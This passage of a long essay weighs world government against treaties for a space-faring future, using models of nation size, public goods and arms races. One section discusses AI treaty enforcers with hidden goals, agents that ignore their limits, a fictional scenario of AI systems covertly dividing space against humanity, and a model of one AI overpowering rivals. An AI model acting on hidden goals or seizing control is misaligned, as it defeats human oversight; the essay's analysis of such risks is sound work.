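The union produces a total net gain of 10, but two of the three regions vote against it. In general, let f be each person's share of the fixed cost under independence, and h the loss from unsuitable laws. Union is worthwhile overall if h is no more than f, but it wins the vote only if h is no more than two-thirds of f. Majority voting can therefore produce too many countries. A review for the Independent Institute points out that predicting the size of nations requires extra assumptions about how people make these decisions, such as whether a majority can split a country.

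The Centre could persuade the North and South to unite by sharing its gains. If each person in the Centre paid 16.67 and each person elsewhere received 8.33, everyone would be 3.33 better off than under independence. But once the regions had united, the Centre could stop paying. Spolaore says such promises need something to make them credible, such as the 1971 treaty in which Italy and Austria agreed on autonomy for Italy's German-speaking province of Bolzano and let the International Court of Justice settle disputes. A world government would have no outside state to hold it to its promises.

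Alesina and Spolaore (2000), in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, add the cost of defence. If the world is divided into N equal countries, each person's defence bill is proportional to

1 − 1/N

With 100 countries, the cost of war is 99% of its maximum. With ten it is 90%, with two it is 50%, and with one it is zero. Merging 100 countries into ten saves only 9 percentage points, while merging the last two saves 50 but also removes the last outside check. These figures assume that any two people in the world are equally likely to have a dispute. If powers in space mostly feared their neighbours, earlier mergers might save more.

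The model also assumes that people in the same country never fight, so a single government has no extra policing costs. A smaller threat of war doesn't always bring the expected savings either, because it makes large countries less necessary. People then form smaller ones, which have to spend more per person on defence.

The analogy with permanent unification fails mainly because people in the model can leave. Alesina and Spolaore assume that nobody can be forced to belong to one country if they would rather belong to another. A singleton could refuse to let anyone secede, leaving people who joined because the laws suited them with no way to leave if the laws or their preferences later changed.

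Real borders also depend on what rulers want. Spolaore shows that a ruler who wants to extract as much money as possible would favour the three-region union even if it were bad for most people, because one government costs less to run than three. So a union's existence is weak evidence that people benefit from it.

Laws can also match people's preferences without leading to a good use of resources. The model adds up how satisfied people are but doesn't measure whether they want the right things. If nobody cared about digital minds, laws that allowed their mistreatment would suit every citizen perfectly, no matter how many countries there were.

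### Goods that everyone values a little

Independent powers may also fail to fund things they all want. Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss this problem in Forethought's work on moral public goods, which are things many people want to exist for moral reasons. An end to factory farming could be one.

In one example, a million people own a galaxy each. Each person values simulations of themselves 1,000 times as much as "consensium", a placeholder for something everyone values, such as happy civilisations, and doesn't care about simulations of others. Acting alone, each person fills their galaxy with copies of themselves. If they all agree to create consensium instead, it fills a million galaxies, and each person is 1,000 times better off. But everyone would be tempted to break the agreement while the others kept it.

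In a second example, there is $100 trillion to spend. People want basic goods for themselves up to a point. Beyond that, they value simulations of themselves five billion times as much as consensium.

| Who decides | Basic goods | Simulations | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | 0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | 0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | 0 | $99 trillion |

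When people act together, each dollar a person contributes is matched by a dollar from every other person, so it buys $10 billion of consensium. Even a very weak moral preference can then determine how people spend nearly everything they have.

Dividing people among separate states could end public funding for consensium. In the second example, if a government taxes only its own citizens, they would support this spending only if there were at least five billion of them. Three equal states would have about 3.3 billion citizens each, so without a treaty, spending on consensium would fall from $99 trillion to zero. In the first example, however, a state needs only 1,000 citizens, so a million people could live in hundreds of separate states and still fund it.

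The harm from political division depends on how many people have a say within each power. A democracy that covered many galaxies could have far more than five billion citizens, and several such powers might fund moral public goods almost as well as a single government. A million tiny states or a few vast dictatorships might not. Forethought would accept a relatively small number of taxing governments instead of one.

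It is less hopeful about voluntary agreements. If a contract takes effect only when everybody signs, one refusal can block it. If 90% is enough, people may hope to be among the 10% who don't contribute. Some might deliberately alter their values so that they no longer cared about the good and nobody would ask them to contribute. A treaty among three states should be easier than a contract among billions of people, since each state would know that its refusal could block the deal.

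Forethought also considers evidential cooperation in large worlds. On this view, someone's choice to fund a widely shared good is evidence that similar agents elsewhere in the universe are doing the same. If that is a good reason to contribute, even a dictator might fund consensium. But only people who accept the underlying decision theory would find this persuasive.

The case for coordination also depends on people's preferences. If people go on giving a fairly fixed share of their wealth to moral causes, as many seem to do today, neither coordination nor a wider distribution of power would change the total given. A single ruler could even give more to moral causes than a coordinated population if selfish wants were strong but easily satisfied. Suppose there are ten billion units of resources and everyone insists on keeping one unit before giving anything away. A billion people would keep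 a tenth of the total, while a single ruler would keep one unit.

People might agree to fund things that aren't good, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively or leaving huge regions of space empty as nature reserves. They might also prefer to cooperate with a smaller group. Someone who values benefits to their own nation 100 times as much as consensium would rather pool resources with a billion compatriots than with all ten billion people. Independent states make this easy, so they might fund plenty of shared goods, but mostly for their own citizens.

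## Preventing war without a single set of values

Under a common law against war, minorities can keep their own territory, and people can still trade and emigrate. Powers might therefore save much of what conflict wastes without agreeing on how the galaxies should be used. The philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), thought people could live at peace without sharing good values. He wrote that even a "race of devils" could form a working state if they were intelligent enough to set up laws that made their selfish aims cancel out.

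Kant was less hopeful about states. He thought reason required a world republic with binding laws, but that states would refuse to join one. He settled for a league that keeps its members from fighting and otherwise leaves them free. He warned that war could still break out at any time under this arrangement, but he preferred it to a single power that had absorbed the other states. He argued that laws weaken as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy.

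Machines could undermine that last step. If every ship carried the same incorruptible machine judges, the law might be as strong in distant galaxies as at home, and the despotism might never collapse. Kant also expected republics to avoid war because the citizens who vote for it have to fight and pay for it, but in a rich society with robot armies they might do neither.

Scholars disagree about whether Kant ultimately wanted a coercive world state. *International Right and Kant's World-Federation* argues that he didn't. Either way, the league he proposed has no means of enforcing its rules. An earlier plan by the Abbé de Saint-Pierre included enforcement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006). In 1713 he proposed an irrevocable alliance of Europe's rulers, with a permanent congress to settle their disputes. If a member defied the congress, all the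 others would attack it and share the expense.

### Four ways to keep the peace

Modern proposals range from a league much like Kant's to a full world government.

| Arrangement | Conflict waste it could remove | Power it needs | How that power could grow or be captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on arms and settlement speed | Races for territory and much of the spending on arms | Inspectors, and the threat that others will rearm | Strong members dictate terms or use inspections to spy |
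| Treaty enforced by jointly verified AI | Also secret rearmament and many broken promises | Machines that can refuse orders or disable weapons | Hidden goals, hacking, or a mistake nobody can repeal |
| Minimal common authority | Also most of the danger from weapons that could destroy everything | More force than its members combined, and access everywhere | Officials treat more and more activities as threats |
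| Full world government | Nearly all of it, apart from defences against aliens | Power to make laws on any subject | One faction takes over everything at once |

An arms treaty can save a lot because rivals' weapons largely cancel out. In the earlier model of arming, when the decisiveness of arms is 0.25, two equal powers each devote 20% of their effort to arms and end up with an income of 0.8. If both cut that share to 5%, they still split the pool equally, but each gets 0.95, so the treaty removes three-quarters of the waste.

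If one power secretly goes back to 20%, it gets about 1.03 and the other gets 0.72. Once the other notices and rearms, both are back at 0.8. The cheater gains about 0.075 for each year it goes undetected, then loses 0.15 for each further year the treaty would have lasted. Patient powers therefore have little reason to cheat, unless a secret lead in weapons would let them conquer the other side.

Breaches of a settlement treaty are harder to punish because nobody could catch a ship that had left at close to the speed of light. Inspectors would have to stop it before launch, which is much easier while everyone lives in one solar system.

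Even large, solid objects can be hard to inspect. Under a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes this case and argues that no comparable verification methods exist for AI. Researchers can partly work out what happens inside an AI system, but not well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

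### Machines that enforce a treaty

AI could make treaties easier to trust. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers AI chips with built-in controls. States could use the chips only to check on one another, and retaliate if they found cheating, or they could have the chips enforce agreed rules directly.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that each state's AI agents follow its orders unless doing so would breach a treaty. States could then show that they were complying while revealing fewer secrets to inspectors. A rising power could also credibly promise not to demand more once it was stronger. In Fearon's account, the inability to make such promises is one cause of war. No central body would hold the weapons, so an attacker would have to corrupt each state's machines separately. But if every state used the same design, one flaw could affect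 them all.

The technology isn't ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that most of the methods it reviews are immature and unlikely to withstand superintelligent AI. *Treaty-Following AI* adds that treaty-following agents might be hijacked by outsiders or ignore the limits placed on them.

A fictional scenario in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) shows how a joint enforcer could be captured from the start. Three rival AI systems design a fourth to police an arms-control treaty, which most governments welcome. Most of those governments don't know that the designers also gave the fourth system a second task, enforcing a division of space that leaves humanity only a quarter. The story isn't evidence that this is likely, but it shows that governments would need to check the enforcer's goals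 as well as the treaty's terms, and that they couldn't leave the checking to the systems that built the enforcer.

An enforcer that nobody can overrule would also be close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even if its only job was to limit weapons. It wouldn't need to impose views on anything else, but everyone would depend on its designers having set the limits correctly.

### An authority that only keeps the peace

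In 1946, Albert Einstein proposed something like a minimal common authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted a world government that would settle disputes between nations in court and have sole control of offensive weapons. Such an authority could police weapons that endanger everyone, which a treaty can't do if a few countries refuse to join.

In space, it is hard to decide what counts as a weapon. A 1,000-tonne ship travelling at 90% of the speed of light carries as much energy as about 28 million one-megaton bombs. Laser arrays that push ships could burn cities, and a factory that copies itself could produce an army. An authority trying to prevent war might have to inspect most industry, and could then demand a say in how people used it. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz warned that a world government would pursue its own organisational interests at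 the expense of its members' freedom.

An authority set up to prevent war would be safer if its constitution let it destroy or confiscate particular machines but not tax, censor or educate anyone. But someone would have to enforce that constitution against an authority stronger than everyone else together. Members could keep purely defensive forces to protect themselves from it, though this would reduce the savings from ending war.

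A full world government could also stop competition from eroding whatever people value, and tax everyone to pay for moral public goods. But it would have the most power to misuse. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr feared that if people didn't already feel part of one community, a world government would have to rule them by authoritarian means. His concern applies especially to a government that joins independent powers with very different values.

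### Most of the savings for less of the risk

Suppose conflict would waste 20% of the endowment. A treaty removes three-quarters of that waste but has a 2% chance of capture, after which the future is worth nothing. A full union removes all of the waste but has a 10% chance of the same disaster. These figures are only illustrative. If everyone otherwise uses resources perfectly and policing is free, the expected values are

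No agreement: 1 − 0.2 = 0.80

Treaty: 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931

Full union: 0.90 × 1 = 0.90

The union is much better than no agreement, but the treaty is better still. Moving from the treaty to the union cuts waste by another five percentage points but raises the risk of capture by eight. So a supporter of full union has to show that it is better than the best limited agreement, not just better than war.

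Fairly small changes can reverse the ranking. In each row below, the other assumptions stay the same.

| Assumption | Value in the example | Union is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of capture under the union | 10% | Below 6.9% |
| Chance of capture under the treaty | 2% | Above 5.3% |
| Share of conflict waste the treaty removes | 75% | Below 59% |
| Conflict waste without any agreement | 20% | Above 33% |
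| Value per unit of resources after capture | 0 | Above 0.38 |
| Chance that the treaty collapses before saving anything | 0 | Above 21% |

The last row represents Kant's worry about leagues. If the treaty had a one-in-four chance of collapsing immediately and bringing back the full 20% waste, its expected value would fall to about 0.894, slightly below the union's.

Small differences in how well each arrangement uses its resources could also change the ranking. If the separate powers under the treaty achieved only 96% as much with each unit of resources as an uncaptured union did, the union would be slightly better. Nobody can estimate such a difference that precisely. If the union alone had to use 5% of its resources for policing, its value would fall to 0.855, which would favor the treaty.

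Weapons that could destroy everything might also change the result, because a treaty that removed three-quarters of ordinary waste might remove much less of the danger from those weapons. A minimal authority could then be the best choice. If it removed 95% of the waste and had a 4% chance of capture, its value would be about 0.95, higher than the treaty's or the union's. But if its power gradually grew to that of a full government, its risk of capture would rise to match the union's.

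### A coalition that becomes a world government

A world government could also arise before anyone had chosen among these arrangements. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two ways this could happen. One country or coalition might become much stronger than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers might agree to cooperate more closely to manage very fast technological change.

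Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, considers the first route. If AI soon begins to improve itself very rapidly, the first project to build AGI could become powerful enough to control everyone else, and whoever governed it would then govern the world. MacAskill and Hadshar ask how to organise the project if this is a serious possibility. They hold their conclusions weakly and don't claim that these would be the best choices all things considered.

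They prefer a project run by several governments to one run by a company or a single state, because other members could resist a government that turned authoritarian. In their simple model, each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If four leaders would have to cooperate to do it, the chance is

0.2⁴ = 0.0016

or 0.16%. This assumes that the leaders' characters are independent. If there were also a 5% chance that one crisis turned all four towards autocracy, the total risk would be a little over 5%, and adding more countries would hardly reduce it. The risk also grows with time. If elections brought in four new leaders every five years, the original 0.16% would become about 3% over a century and 27% over a thousand years. The model therefore supports a coalition as a short-term arrangement much better than as a permanent one.

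MacAskill and Hadshar would also limit the coalition to democracies. They doubt that the United States would give up enough power for a global democracy, and fear that pushing for one might lead the country to act alone. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of having a strong leader or the army run their own country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. This is weak evidence about how a global electorate would vote, because people who approve of a strong leader at home may not want one for the world.

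MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people does much more for moral diversity than going from there to all eight billion. The first step multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while the second multiplies it by only 80.

This is plausible if a coalition needs only a few people with the right values. If one person in a million has them, a random group of 100 million would contain about 100, and further members would add little. But a coalition's citizens aren't a random group. If rich democracies share a blind spot, 100 million more of their voters might not correct it, while a much smaller number of outsiders could.

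The number of people is also a poor guide to what they would agree to fund. In the earlier example of moral public goods, people supported spending on consensium only if at least five billion of them shared the cost. A coalition of 100 million would spend nothing on it, whereas a democracy of eight billion would spend almost everything. Those preferences are extreme, but if people had similar ones, going from 100 million people to everyone would be the more important step.

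MacAskill and Hadshar recommend giving each member country a fixed share of votes, roughly in proportion to its population. If each country had one vote, each of about 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. If each person had one vote, a country could take control by creating digital citizens as fast as possible. They admit that fixed shares could become very unfair, which is one reason to make the first rules temporary. If two countries start with equal populations and votes, and one grows by 3% a year while the other doesn't grow, each citizen of the smaller country has about 370 times as much voting power after 200 years.

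### Would a temporary authority give up power?

The note proposes an agreement that binds members to renegotiate the government after a fixed number of years, when they might have thought more about it and have better advice. *How to make the future better* proposes expiry dates for major laws and institutions in general. It quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. If digital minds thought 1,000 times as fast as humans, 20 calendar years would give them 20,000 years of experience, so the essay suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation.

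Its main example of success is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Its members started negotiating permanent agreements after five years, and these took effect four years later.

Intelsat shows that governments can replace interim rules on schedule or fairly soon afterwards. But it had no army, and its members could have refused to cooperate if it had ignored the agreement. The dictators of the Roman Republic are a closer comparison. For about three centuries, Rome limited dictators' emergency powers to six months, and dictators generally gave them up. But Julius Caesar became dictator for life after his legions won him a civil war.

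Whether rulers leave on time depends largely on what would happen if they tried to stay. Suppose leaving on time is worth 60 to them, keeping power is worth 100, and trying to keep it but failing is worth nothing. Leaving is then the better choice if an attempt to stay has less than a 60% chance of success. The chance may well be lower than that if members keep half of the world's forces, but it is probably much higher if the authority alone has offensive weapons, as Einstein wanted. Giving an authority more force to prevent war therefore also makes its expiry date harder to enforce.

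AI could help if the authority's machines stopped obeying it on the expiry date. Its members would have to check the machines in advance and make sure that the authority couldn't reprogram them or postpone the date by declaring an emergency. The same technology could make an institution permanent if the machines were given a different instruction.

A known end date can also encourage rearmament. If limits on weapons expire in year 20, a power that expects its rivals to arm in year 21 has a reason to start secretly in year 19. The ban on war could instead continue by default while rules about voting, space resources and the rights of digital minds expired. Members would then have to reconsider the questions they were most likely to have gotten wrong, without risking war each time.

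Requiring members to renew the rules regularly doesn't guarantee that the rules will change. If members had a 90% chance of renewing them at each 20-year vote, the same rules would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten votes, or 200 years. Their survival could be a good result if people understood the choice and kept approving the rules, but it would be worrying if the authority controlled what people learned about the alternatives.

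### How long to wait

Powers that stay separate under a treaty can still unite later, whereas a permanent union may be impossible to undo. By Ord's figures, waiting 10,000 years would lose only about one part in 500,000 of the reachable galaxies, and people could use the time to design a better constitution.

Suppose that uniting now has a 10% chance of total loss, and that waiting would cut this to 5%. Waiting then raises the value of the union from 0.90 to 0.95. But the opportunity to unite might disappear, leaving powers that waste 20% of everything on conflict. If z is the chance of this, waiting is better when

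0.95(1 − z) + 0.80z > 0.90

which means that z must be less than a third. If the opportunity disappeared because the powers had settled into a stable treaty worth 0.931, waiting would be better however large z was. So the case for uniting quickly depends on a real danger that the alternative is serious conflict, and not merely on the chance that people will never unite.

A division of space could end the opportunity if each power had territory that it could defend with few resources and did not want to share. A sudden lead in technology could end it much sooner. In a model of rival AI systems, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that the leader becomes the only remaining system if it can prepare an attack before the next system catches up and prepares a defence. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes three, a lead of more than 27 days is enough. They tentatively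 think a world with several powers is safer for humanity, but say that persistent conflict could reverse that judgement.

*How to make the future better* suggests ways to keep the choice open. New laws or treaties could forbid travel beyond the solar system without international agreement, except for missions that others could verify were scientific. Other restrictions could take effect only when the space economy reached 1% of Earth's. People who think rapid expansion is unlikely might accept these because they would expect them never to apply.

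But a 1% trigger could come too late. If the space economy doubled every year while Earth's stayed the same size, it would be larger than Earth's within seven years. If it doubled every month, that would take seven months. Governments would have to agree on inspections and penalties before the trigger, because they might not have time to negotiate them afterwards.

### The danger of getting to unification

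An attempt to unite could cause the kind of war it was meant to prevent. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought Saint-Pierre's proposed alliance was perfectly rational, but he believed only a revolution could create it. He feared that the revolution might do more harm at once than the alliance would prevent for ages. The political theorist James Burnham likewise thought a world state could arise only through conquest.

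Rousseau's comparison can give a different result on a cosmic scale. A war on Earth that delayed settlement by a million years would be a catastrophe for the people living through it, but the loss of galaxies from the delay would be much smaller than the loss from a conflict that wasted 20% of everything. The lasting dangers are that the war ends civilisation or that the winner imposes worse values than a voluntary union would have had.

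If forcing a union had a 5% chance of ending civilisation, the value of the union in the earlier example would fall from 0.90 to 0.855. That is still better than no agreement, but well below the treaty. Conquest would probably also raise the 10% risk of capture, since whoever ended up in charge would have been willing to conquer the world. If that risk rose to 16%, the forced union would be worth slightly less than no agreement.

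States that fear unification could also start a war to stop it. Forethought warns that countries outside an AGI coalition might steal its technology, neglect safety to catch up, or attack its facilities. Outsiders can see a coalition as the start of their own defeat even when its members see it as a safe first step. In 1949, for example, the Atlantic Union Committee proposed a federal union of democracies that would grow into a free world government, and Soviet leaders condemned it as a move in the Cold War.

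Forethought therefore recommends giving outsiders large benefits and credible assurances that the coalition won't violate their sovereignty. Sharing could also suit the leading power. *How to make the future better* points out that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. This holds for anyone who values each additional slice less than the last. A ruler who values every galaxy equally would be indifferent between the two if fighting destroyed nothing, and would prefer to share only because it destroys part of the pie.

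Outsiders would also have to believe that the coalition would keep its promises once it no longer needed their consent. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses this problem for AI benefit-sharing agreements, which a leading state could easily abandon as its advantage grew. The coalition's promises would be most believable if it gave up the means to break them while outsiders were still strong enough to insist on it.
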